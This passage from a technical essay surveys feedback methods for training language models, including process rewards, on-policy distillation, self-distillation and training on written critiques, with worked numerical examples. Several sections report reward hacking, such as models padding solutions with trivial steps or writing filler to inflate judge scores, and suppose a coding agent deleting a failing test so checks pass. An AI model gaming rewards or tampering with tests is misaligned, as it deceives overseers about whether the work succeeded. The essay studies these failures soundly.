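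Hoffman's own account of induction supports the argument about drives. He holds that an explanation such as "you hurt her" works because it directs the child's attention to another person's distress, which the child already has some capacity to feel bad about. *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children with Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) provides evidence that the child's temperament also matters. Among fearful toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline later showed a stronger conscience. Among fearless ones, discipline made little difference, and a warm, cooperative relationship with the mother was the better predictor. The study is correlational, but it fits the view that the same words have different effects on learners with different motives. An experiment on a model would therefore need to vary the reason given for a rule separately from whatever motives the model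 had before it read the reason.

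## Experiments that change how often a model is graded

Suppose a language model has to work out what a shop earns if it has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 6 and sells the rest at two for a dollar. The model writes four steps, and the third is wrong because it multiplies by two instead of dividing. The table shows how three kinds of numerical feedback would change the probability of each step.

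| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward | Teacher's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 pencils | Down | Up | Almost no change |
| 2. 36 − 6 = 30 left to sell | Down | Up | Almost no change |
| 3. 30 × 2 = $60 | Down | Down | Sharply down at "×" |
| 4. The shop earns $60 | Down | Down | Almost no change |

GRPO's outcome reward pushes down every token of a failed attempt equally if another attempt in the group succeeds. Over many attempts, the pushes on steps that right and wrong solutions share tend to cancel out, but feedback on every step or token could let the model learn from fewer attempts.

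In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, and counted that step and every later one as incorrect. The process column uses this rule, so the fourth step goes down even though it follows correctly from the third. The column also shows each grade affecting only its own step, which is not true of every algorithm.

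The last column compares the student model's probability for each token with that of a stronger model, its teacher. The teacher would divide at the third step, so the multiplication sign gets a large penalty. But "$60" follows naturally from the faulty line, so the teacher gives it about the same probability as the student does. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives a real example, a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The method penalised the phrases that led the student to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

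### Grading each step

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. Training on final answers and training on human-written solutions, which they counted as process feedback, led to similar rates of wrong final answers (23.5% and 22.3%). But the best model trained directly on final answers, with almost no human solutions to copy, used faulty reasoning in 12.4% of its right answers, compared with 3.8% for a model graded on every step.

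However, the model with step grades had first imitated human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues combined the same imitation with rewards for final answers alone, the rate was 3.7%, so imitation may explain most of the gap. The figures are also rough, since counting only the errors that both human raters saw would reduce 12.4% to 2.1%.

The step grades came from a process reward model, a second model trained on human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. To their surprise, its predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Reinforcement learning against this model reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%, so grading each step does not always require human step labels.

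Lightman and colleagues collected human labels on a larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in a dataset called PRM800K. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), their process reward models consistently beat outcome reward models on reasoning tasks, but the cost of labelling became the bottleneck. A later method, Math-Shepherd, estimates the labels automatically by completing a solution many times from each step and counting how often the final answer is right. In the pencil problem, six of eight completions might reach the right answer after the second step, and none after the third.

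Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model to choose among finished solutions. Using such a model as a reward is riskier, because reinforcement learning steers the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that automatic answer checks had removed the vulnerability to gaming, and that a process reward model brings it back at the level of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) makes a similar point but accepts that step grades help a model learn which steps mattered.

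*ScalePRM* (2025) gives examples of this gaming. One reward gave the average step grade a weight of 40% and the verdict on the whole solution 60%, and the model learned to write more and more steps. In the pencil problem, half of the four steps are correct, so the step grades contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the reward. If the model adds sixteen trivial but correct steps before the mistake, 18 of 20 steps are correct and the contribution rises to 0.36, although the answer is still wrong. Another reward, which divided by the number of steps, led the model to write solutions with a single step. With a third reward, the model learned to append extra solutions.

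It can also be hard to define a step. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports dividing reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit markers, and grading the pieces with a judge model, fixed rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs helped, for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A design that seemed plausible for algebra did not suit logical inference. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also finds that process reward models generalise less well than other rewards because each subject needs its own definition of a step. An outcome check doesn't require defining a step, which helps explain why large-scale reinforcement learning has relied on it so heavily.

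### When an outcome reward runs out

Outcome rewards become less useful as a model improves. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Early in training, about 40% of attempts had an advantage of zero because all eight attempts at the same problem had passed or all eight had failed. This share later rose to 69%, mostly because the model solved more problems on every attempt. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

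Tan and colleagues also replaced the outcome reward with a judge model's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the reasoning. They call this a process reward, but it is one number for the whole solution, so it makes the feedback more informative without making it more frequent. Accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. The model then began writing longer and longer answers, which earned higher grades from the judge. Some time after step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward approached its maximum. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

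The PAPO method adds two advantages together. The outcome advantage compares all the attempts by whether the answer is right. The process advantage compares only the correct attempts, by the judge's grade, so an attempt with a wrong answer cannot gain anything from the judge, however long it is. If all eight attempts are correct and the judge gives six of them a 1 and two of them a 0.5, the outcome advantage is zero for all of them, but the process advantage is +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two.

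With PAPO, the share of attempts without an advantage stayed at about 44% and accuracy reached 51.3%. Multiplying the two rewards gave only 46.7%, because when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the gap between them outweighs the differences in quality among the right ones. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's grades with random ones, the model did worse than with the outcome reward alone. So the extra updates helped only because of what the grades contained. The judge could compare each attempt with a reference solution, which developers often lack outside mathematics.

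### Grading every token

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token of the student's own attempts. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given each token in the same context. In Thinking Machines' version, the advantage of a token is:

advantage = log π_teacher(token | context) − log π_student(token | context)

This replaces Ψ in the policy-gradient formula. Suppose that at the third step of the pencil problem the student gives "×" a probability of 0.6 and "÷" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.03 and 0.97. If the student writes "×", that token's advantage is log 0.03 − log 0.6, or about −3.0. If it writes "÷", the advantage is about +0.9. If both models give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which takes much less computation than writing one, and it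 can start reading before the student finishes.

The negative of this advantage, averaged over the tokens the student might write, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The feedback is less dense than it looks. *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues) found that most tokens carry almost no signal, while a few very large penalties can dominate the update and suppress plausible lines of reasoning too early.

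The best-known results come from the Qwen3 Technical Report. After imitating a teacher's solutions, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, excluding the time spent training the teacher. Thinking Machines also used on-policy distillation, raising a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated by extrapolation that continued imitation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation.

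*Pass the Baton* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as standard in post-training. The teacher can be a larger model or, in self-distillation, the student itself with written feedback added to its context.

### When the teacher is wrong

Thinking Machines calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a student that matches its teacher closely always does what the teacher would probably do. This prevents bad behaviour only to the extent that the teacher avoids it. If a teacher often deletes failing tests, it gives a student's delete command a high probability, so distillation doesn't discourage the deletion.

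Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, identify two ways a mistaken teacher can do harm. If the student finds a correct solution that the teacher would rarely write, distillation makes that solution less likely. If the student writes a wrong solution to which the teacher also gives a high probability, distillation does not discourage it. Their method first checks the final answer. The student learns from the teacher on a correct attempt only if the teacher gives the attempt a higher probability than the student does, and on an incorrect attempt only if the teacher gives it a lower one.

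With a teacher about nine times the size of the student, this raised average scores by 2.9 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and by 2.8 points when the models could write longer answers. The student still became worse at following detailed instructions than before training. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) applies a similar rule to individual tokens. When the rule was reversed, so that the student learned only from the tokens it would otherwise have ignored, the student still improved, but less than with ordinary distillation. The teacher's probabilities therefore helped somewhat even where they conflicted with the answer check.

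*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) uses a simpler precaution, which is to have the teacher attempt each problem several times and rely on it only if it succeeds often enough. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) shows why this could matter. On tasks that the teacher never solved, two students found solutions, but further distillation removed many of them, and the students' success rates fell 27.4 and 22.1 points from their peaks. On tasks that the teacher always solved, their success rates stayed near their peaks.

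Even a capable teacher can become unreliable partway through a student's attempt, so token-level feedback can be weakest where the student most needs correcting. In *O²PD* (2026), a teacher that solved 85.8% of problems on its own did worse the more of a student's text it had to continue from. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that accuracy declined markedly with length when the student's attempt ended in a wrong answer. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains that after a mistake the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the faulty argument and turning back. The "$60" in the pencil problem is an example of continuing. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that when students trained only on problems they had failed, they matched the teacher more closely but became less accurate on new problems.

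### Sparse rewards for exploring, dense feedback for compressing

A teacher can pass on only what it already does, whereas an outcome reward can reinforce a solution that no teacher has written. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* to decide which model should train on a limited supply of problems with checkable answers. They wanted a good 1.7-billion-parameter model and could use an 8-billion-parameter model as its teacher.

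| Training of the small model | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards, with no teacher | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the original teacher | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from the teacher after it trained on outcome rewards | 79.3% | 25.2% |

A larger model made a good teacher only if it had first trained on the outcome rewards. It could make better use of them because a larger model succeeds more often, which makes a pass/fail result more informative. Sang and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards suit models that can explore, while dense feedback suits compressing what those models find into a smaller model.

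In the first stage of distillation, the student learned to match the teacher on text the teacher had written. In the second, called on-policy distillation, it learned to match the teacher on its own attempts. The score on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, was 77.6% without the first stage and 76.0% without the second. An untrained student rarely writes the tokens its teacher favours, so on-policy distillation initially has few of them to reinforce.

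Outcome rewards became useful for the small model once distillation had improved it. In a version of the experiment that saved half the problems for training with outcome rewards after distillation, these rewards raised the model's MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%. The same number of extra updates on old problems raised it only to 75.7%. Sang and colleagues found the same ranking of the three approaches with Llama models and on programming tasks. The comparison held the number of labelled problems constant but not the amount of computation, and training a large teacher takes a lot of it. The largest student had 8 billion parameters.

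### Does imitation memorise?

Imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also gives a target for every token. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a navigation task, a model learned to follow directions by choosing compass points such as "north", then had to choose relative directions such as "left". In a card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

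With the new navigation rule, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. The prompt included the new rule each time, so the models trained by imitation had lost some of their ability to apply written instructions.

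This was not a clean test of sparse against dense feedback, because the models that received reinforcement learning had first had some imitation training, which they needed to produce answers in the right format. The program that checked their answers also returned a written message, which they could use to try again.

Later work has weakened the claim in the paper's title. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the failure and attributed it to training on a single fixed prompt, which may teach a shallow link between particular words and actions. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested models at many points during imitation training. Performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss but generally did not beat the best earlier version.

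Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation often give imitation much less data. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, whereas imitation normally used one correct solution. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning. With one solution per problem, imitation generalised less well than reinforcement learning. It nearly matched reinforcement learning when both had the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000, and fully matched it when they also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts in the imitation data. They suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because many contain correct intermediate steps.

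The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a version of the same model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and only 10% from a larger model. Imitation can therefore pass on the benefits of sparse rewards, as it did for Sang and colleagues, but this experiment does not show that imitation alone could have found the solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference between the two methods. In its analysis, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while imitation strengthens only those in the demonstrations. It also reports an exception, in which a Qwen3 model trained by imitation beat the reinforcement learning models on hard science questions.

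### Frequent feedback or the model's own attempts?

Comparing imitation with reinforcement learning varies both how often the model gets feedback and whose text it trains on. These tend to change together because a grader needs an attempt to grade, and the model usually writes that attempt.

| | The model's own attempts | Someone else's text |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per attempt | Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | Training on stored attempts with grades |
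| A signal for every token | On-policy distillation | Imitation |

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) points out that on-policy distillation combines the dense feedback of imitation with the on-policy data of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation therefore helps to separate the effect of feedback frequency from that of on-policy data. If the method behaves like reinforcement learning in some respect, infrequent feedback cannot be the cause. The separation is incomplete because the feedback comes from a teacher's probabilities instead of an answer check.

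Researchers have studied this question most in relation to forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's old skills better than imitation, even when both reached the same performance on a new task. They explain this by how far each method moves the model from its starting point. Suppose a model must respond to a picture of an even digit by naming any even digit, and it starts by giving "2" a probability of 0.5, "4" a probability of 0.2 and the odd digits the remaining 0.3. Reinforcement learning accepts both even answers, so it can keep their proportions and end at 0.71 for "2" and 0.29 for "4". Imitation of a teacher who always says "4" moves all the probability to "4". Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.36 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

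In an experiment with a small network on a task like this, a version of this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network to imitate demonstrations chosen to change it as little as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

They then compared four methods on science questions to find out which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible. Two trained on the model's own attempts and two on text from elsewhere. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts caused less forgetting, including one that only imitated the model's correct answers. That method reinforces every token of a correct answer equally, much as ordinary imitation does, so the advantage came from training on the model's own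 text. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that imitation caused more forgetting, across several models and datasets. Smaller updates reduced the forgetting, but imitation then taught the new task less well.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample to the explanation based on distance. A model trained with reinforcement learning moved further from its original output probabilities than one trained by imitation, yet it kept more of its earlier ability.

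In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran a more controlled test in which every student received feedback from its teacher on every token. They separately varied whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's, the size of each update, and whether the measure of distance between student and teacher gave more weight to tokens the teacher favoured (forward KL) or tokens the student favoured (reverse KL). The best average accuracy was 72% with the students' own text and 73% with the teachers'. Forgetting depended mainly on the size of the updates. Performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points with small updates and fell by 11 to 14 points with large ones, whichever text the students used.

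This conflicts with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also tried many settings for each method. One possible reason is that Piskorz and colleagues' students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, whereas ordinary imitation uses only the token the demonstrator wrote. With the fuller signal and forward KL, small updates were enough to learn the new task. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most solutions were short.

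Training on the student models' own attempts helped them generalise to harder arithmetic puzzles, where accuracy was 10 to 15% higher with either measure of distance. The frequency of feedback was the same throughout, so it cannot explain this advantage. The advantage also did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning, after which some of the initially worst models performed best.

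Piskorz and colleagues also tested whether students pick up habits unrelated to the task, by instructing the teacher to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish. The exceptions were those trained on their own attempts with reverse KL. When one of these students began an attempt in English, the teacher still gave English continuations a reasonable probability, so training put little pressure on the student to switch. A teacher's habit of taking shortcuts might spread or fail to spread in the same way, but it would be harder to notice than a change of language.

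## Experiments that train on written feedback

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student. Written feedback can supply one without a larger model, because a model often does better after reading a correction. It is harder to make the improvement last once the correction is removed. Suppose the coding agent writes a leap-year function and the test program prints "is_leap(1900) returned True, expected False". Neither policy-gradient training nor imitation can use this message directly. Researchers have tried several methods of training on such feedback, but nearly all the experiments measured skill at a task rather than alignment.

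### Rewriting an answer and imitating the result

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested an early method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), on summaries of Reddit posts. A person read a model-written summary and commented on its most important shortcoming. A version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters then read the post, the summary and the comment, and wrote five revised summaries. The same model estimated which revision made best use of the comment. Finally, the researchers trained a GPT-3 model to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

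The comment affects the trained model only through the revision, so anything the revision misses is lost. Human raters found that 57% of the chosen revisions addressed the comment's main point, as did 31% of revisions written without the comment, since some faults are easy to spot. Raters preferred the revision to the original summary 59% of the time when the model was only told to improve the summary, and 64% of the time when it also had the comment. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from writing a second draft.

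On new posts, raters preferred the ILF model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model that imitated human summaries and 27.3% for one that imitated the original, uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over imitating human summaries could be due to chance. Even performing about as well is surprising, because the human summaries were better than the revisions used in ILF. Scheurer and colleagues found that the model could fit the revisions more closely than the human summaries, perhaps because a similar model had written them.

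The same annotators also compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. Generating 64 summaries and keeping the one with the highest reward beat one round of ILF. Doing the same with the ILF model worked best, and in a separate evaluation raters preferred its summaries to human ones 50.8% of the time. Comments and comparisons therefore seem to provide partly different information. Best-of-64 sampling has to generate 64 summaries every time someone uses the model, so its advantage over ILF does not show that a comparison is worth more than a comment.

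ILF requires a model that can act on a comment. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models of different sizes to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and under 2% for smaller ones. Later experiments show that much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, can now use feedback, but some minimum ability is still necessary.

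Human comments are also expensive and vary in quality. Collecting 5,000 examples and running the evaluations cost $40,000, or $8 per example, though this also paid for a comparison and a human summary in each example. An earlier paper by the same group, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries from 100 comments. In the 2023 study, crowd workers wrote the comments, and 100 of them were not enough to beat the model that had written the original summaries. The researchers had written the earlier comments themselves, often stating what the new summary should include, and they suspect that this explains much of the difference.

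Training a model to give the feedback can reduce the cost. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) used small feedback models to pick out desirable behaviour for an agent to imitate. This method outperformed ordinary imitation on three instruction-following benchmarks. The feedback models also helped agents adapt to new environments without new demonstrations, which is a stronger test of generalisation than testing on new posts from the same website.

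### Rescoring an old answer after reading the feedback

ILF turns a comment into a whole new text and so loses track of where the old one went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keep the old attempt and use the feedback to grade each of its tokens. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task.
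2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The same model, with the feedback added to its prompt, computes the probability that it would now give each token of the old attempt. In this role it is called the self-teacher.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the self-teacher's.

Ignoring some refinements, the advantage of a token is:

advantage = log π(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | task, earlier tokens)

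This is the formula for on-policy distillation, except that both probabilities come from the same model. Suppose the agent writes "return year % 4 == 0" and ends the line there, which wrongly makes 1900 a leap year. The correct rule continues with "and", followed by an exception for century years.

| Next token after "year % 4 == 0" | Probability without the error message | Probability with it | Log-ratio | Effect of training |
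|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.8 | Less likely |
| "and" | 0.3 | 0.8 | +1.0 | More likely |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | No change |

The error message only has to make the model more likely to apply the rule for century years, which it has already learned, so the message doesn't need to contain a solution. If the model had never learned that rule, the message might barely change its probabilities, leaving little to learn from. SDPO adjusts the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so "and" becomes more likely even though the agent never wrote it. Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetrical measure of distance to make training more stable, so the real updates differ somewhat from these log-ratios.

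Feedback can also mislead a self-teacher. If the agent deletes the leap-year test, the remaining tests pass without an error message. SDPO gives the self-teacher successful attempts as examples of correct solutions, so it would reinforce the deletion, much as a pass/fail reward would. A comment from someone who had read the changes could prevent this, but the experiments used automatic feedback.

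The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. However, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, the experiment used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. Training used half of each problem's tests and evaluation used all of them, so the result measures whether the programs were correct, but not whether the model could solve new problems.

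Hübotter and colleagues tested whether richer information helps without more frequent feedback by averaging SDPO's token advantages into one number per attempt. This version still beat GRPO, so richer information helped on its own. Using a separate advantage for each token improved the results further. But besides error messages, the self-teacher was also given a successful attempt from the same group, if there was one, when it rescored the failures. The next table gives the model's accuracy after 60 training steps with different kinds of information.

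| What the self-teacher read | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt it was rescoring | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO did about as well as GRPO, which had trained for longer. Most of SDPO's advantage came from combining error messages with correct solutions. Adding the model's original attempt made the results worse because it biased the self-teacher towards repeating that attempt. In another experiment, on science questions and tool use, the self-teacher read only the model's successful attempts, with no written comments. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on some tasks. Much of SDPO's gain may therefore come from using successful attempts more efficiently rather than from written feedback.

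Very hard problems give better evidence that the written feedback itself helps, because there are no successful attempts for the model to read. GRPO cannot learn anything from a problem until one attempt succeeds, whereas every failure produces an error message. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving even once in 64 attempts, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the error messages in the prompt. The conversation may have done worse partly because it ran out of space for old messages. The self-teacher could solve almost none of these problems at first, so feedback can help a model improve gradually even if it doesn't lead straight to a correct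 answer.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO, probably because the model made poor use of the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on instruction following, general knowledge and writing, which neither method had trained it on. Its average score on these tasks fell slightly less after SDPO (from 43.5 to 42.4) than after GRPO (to 41.8).

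### When a better-informed teacher makes a worse student

Giving the self-teacher more information does not always help the student. Kim and colleagues gave a reasoning model different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve. They counted uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model read | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
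|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and a full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the solution writes short answers that express little uncertainty. A student that learns to write this way must then solve new problems without seeing the solution. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%.

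The same thing happened with SDPO. Training with full solutions lowered the model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Showing the self-teacher only the final write-up did less harm but still left the model below its starting score. To test the cause, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words. Accuracy fell again, though by less than with SDPO, so losing these words explains at least part of the drop.

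This seems to conflict with the good results in science and programming, where SDPO's answers were also much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The chemistry questions came in only six types, and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems throughout. In their own tests, SDPO training progressed quickly with up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. A model can answer familiar problems well in a confident style, but it often has to detect its own errors to solve unfamiliar ones.

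These results contradict the idea that more informative feedback always generalises better, but they concern solutions rather than critiques. An error message reveals much less than a solution and may leave the self-teacher more uncertain, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### Learning to give the revised answer first

In Song and colleagues' method, RL from Text Feedback, the model reads a critique and writes a second attempt, as in ILF. Training then makes the model more likely to produce successful second attempts from the original prompt, without the critique. Unlike in ILF, the model also learns from second attempts that fail.

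The size of each update depends on how the revision compares with the model's first attempts:

advantage = reward for the revised answer − average reward for the first answers

Suppose two of a model's eight first answers are right, and all eight are right after it revises them using critiques. Comparing the revisions with one another, as GRPO would, gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the critiques even though they helped it fix every wrong answer. Comparing the revisions with the first answers instead gives each an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the updates stop only when the model no longer needs the critiques.

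Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on logic puzzles, mathematics and stories, using critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tested the model's first answers, which it wrote without any critique. The second method in the table, feedback prediction, trains the model to predict the critic's feedback.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques in the prompt | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
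|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Merely letting the model read critiques during training rarely improved its first answers. The model learned to use critiques well, but this didn't help when it had to answer without one. A puzzle called Binary Matrix was an exception. There, this approach raised accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO.

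The gains from self-distillation carried over to other kinds of writing, but they were largest when the test closely resembled the training. When the model was trained only on stories, self-distillation beat ordinary GRPO by 2.0 points on stories and by 0.8 points on WritingBench.

In a further test, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well on both logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. But the critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the student, so some of the benefit may have come from the critic's greater skill, as in distillation from a stronger teacher. The experiment also did not separate critiques that gave reasons from those that only located a mistake or suggested a fix.

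### Predicting the feedback or asking for praise

Training a model to predict critiques of its own attempts produced the best results in the table for logic and mathematics. The model still trains on rewards, but it also reads its attempt and learns to predict the critic's words, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. When success is rare, the model learns little from rewards, but it can learn something from the critique of every failed attempt. Song and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis, which they describe as idealised, of how predicting critiques could develop internal features that rare rewards would barely change.

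A model trained in this way can also criticise its own answers when no critic is available. On logic puzzles and mathematics, up to five rounds of self-criticism improved its accuracy, mostly in the first few rounds.

Another approach puts the feedback before the answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, collected a model's answers with comments on them, then trained the model to produce each answer when given the question and the comment. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. To get a good answer from it, a user adds a favourable comment to the question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn such a comment. An ideal version would follow Bayes' rule:

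P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose a model's answers are correct and clear 20% of the time, correct but rambling 30% of the time, and wrong 50% of the time. A reviewer writes "correct and concise" about these three kinds of answer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.01. Multiplying each kind's frequency by its probability of getting the comment gives 0.16, 0.06 and 0.005, which rescale to about 71%, 27% and 2%. Asking for the comment "correct and concise" would therefore reduce wrong answers from 50% to about 2%. Nobody has to convert the comment into a score, and even harsh comments are useful in training because the model learns from them what to avoid.

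Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using comments from the small model GPT-5-nano. Training on a fixed collection of answers raised average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%. They then had the model write new answers, each in response to a favourable comment, and trained it on these answers with fresh comments. Accuracy reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using scores from GPT-5-nano. On IFEval, a test of following instructions that was not part of training, the two methods scored 39.0% and 38.5%. Comments therefore worked about as well as scores in this experiment. The researchers also used the correctness of answers to choose which ones to include in the initial collection, so the training did not rely on comments alone.

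The quality of the comments made some difference. In a smaller version of the experiment, comments in the style of a professional reviewer led to 35.3% accuracy, while casual comments in the style of an ordinary user led to 32.8%. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, so the comparison leaves out the mistakes and disagreements of real users. Even accurate comments sometimes caused problems. When the researchers asked for concise answers, the comments praised the answers for being concise, but further training made them even shorter, and their length began to collapse.

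When Luo and colleagues trained the model only to predict GPT-5-nano's brief comments, its accuracy fell to 9.1%. Prediction helped in Song and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they used longer critiques and kept training on rewards at the same time.

A model that learns to match its answers to any comment will give worse answers when the comment is unfavourable. Luo and colleagues' model got 68.5% of one set of mathematics problems right with a favourable comment, but 17.1% with a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete, as they had trained it to do. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models trained to respond to critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones. If a reviewer told the coding agent that the leap-year test was obsolete, an agent that had learned to do this might delete the test.

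### Editing a text instead of the model

Feedback can also improve a piece of text without changing the weights of the model that writes it. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) starts with a text such as a program, a prompt or the written formula of a molecule. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator decides whether it is better than the current best and explains why. The model then reads all the explanations so far and tries again.

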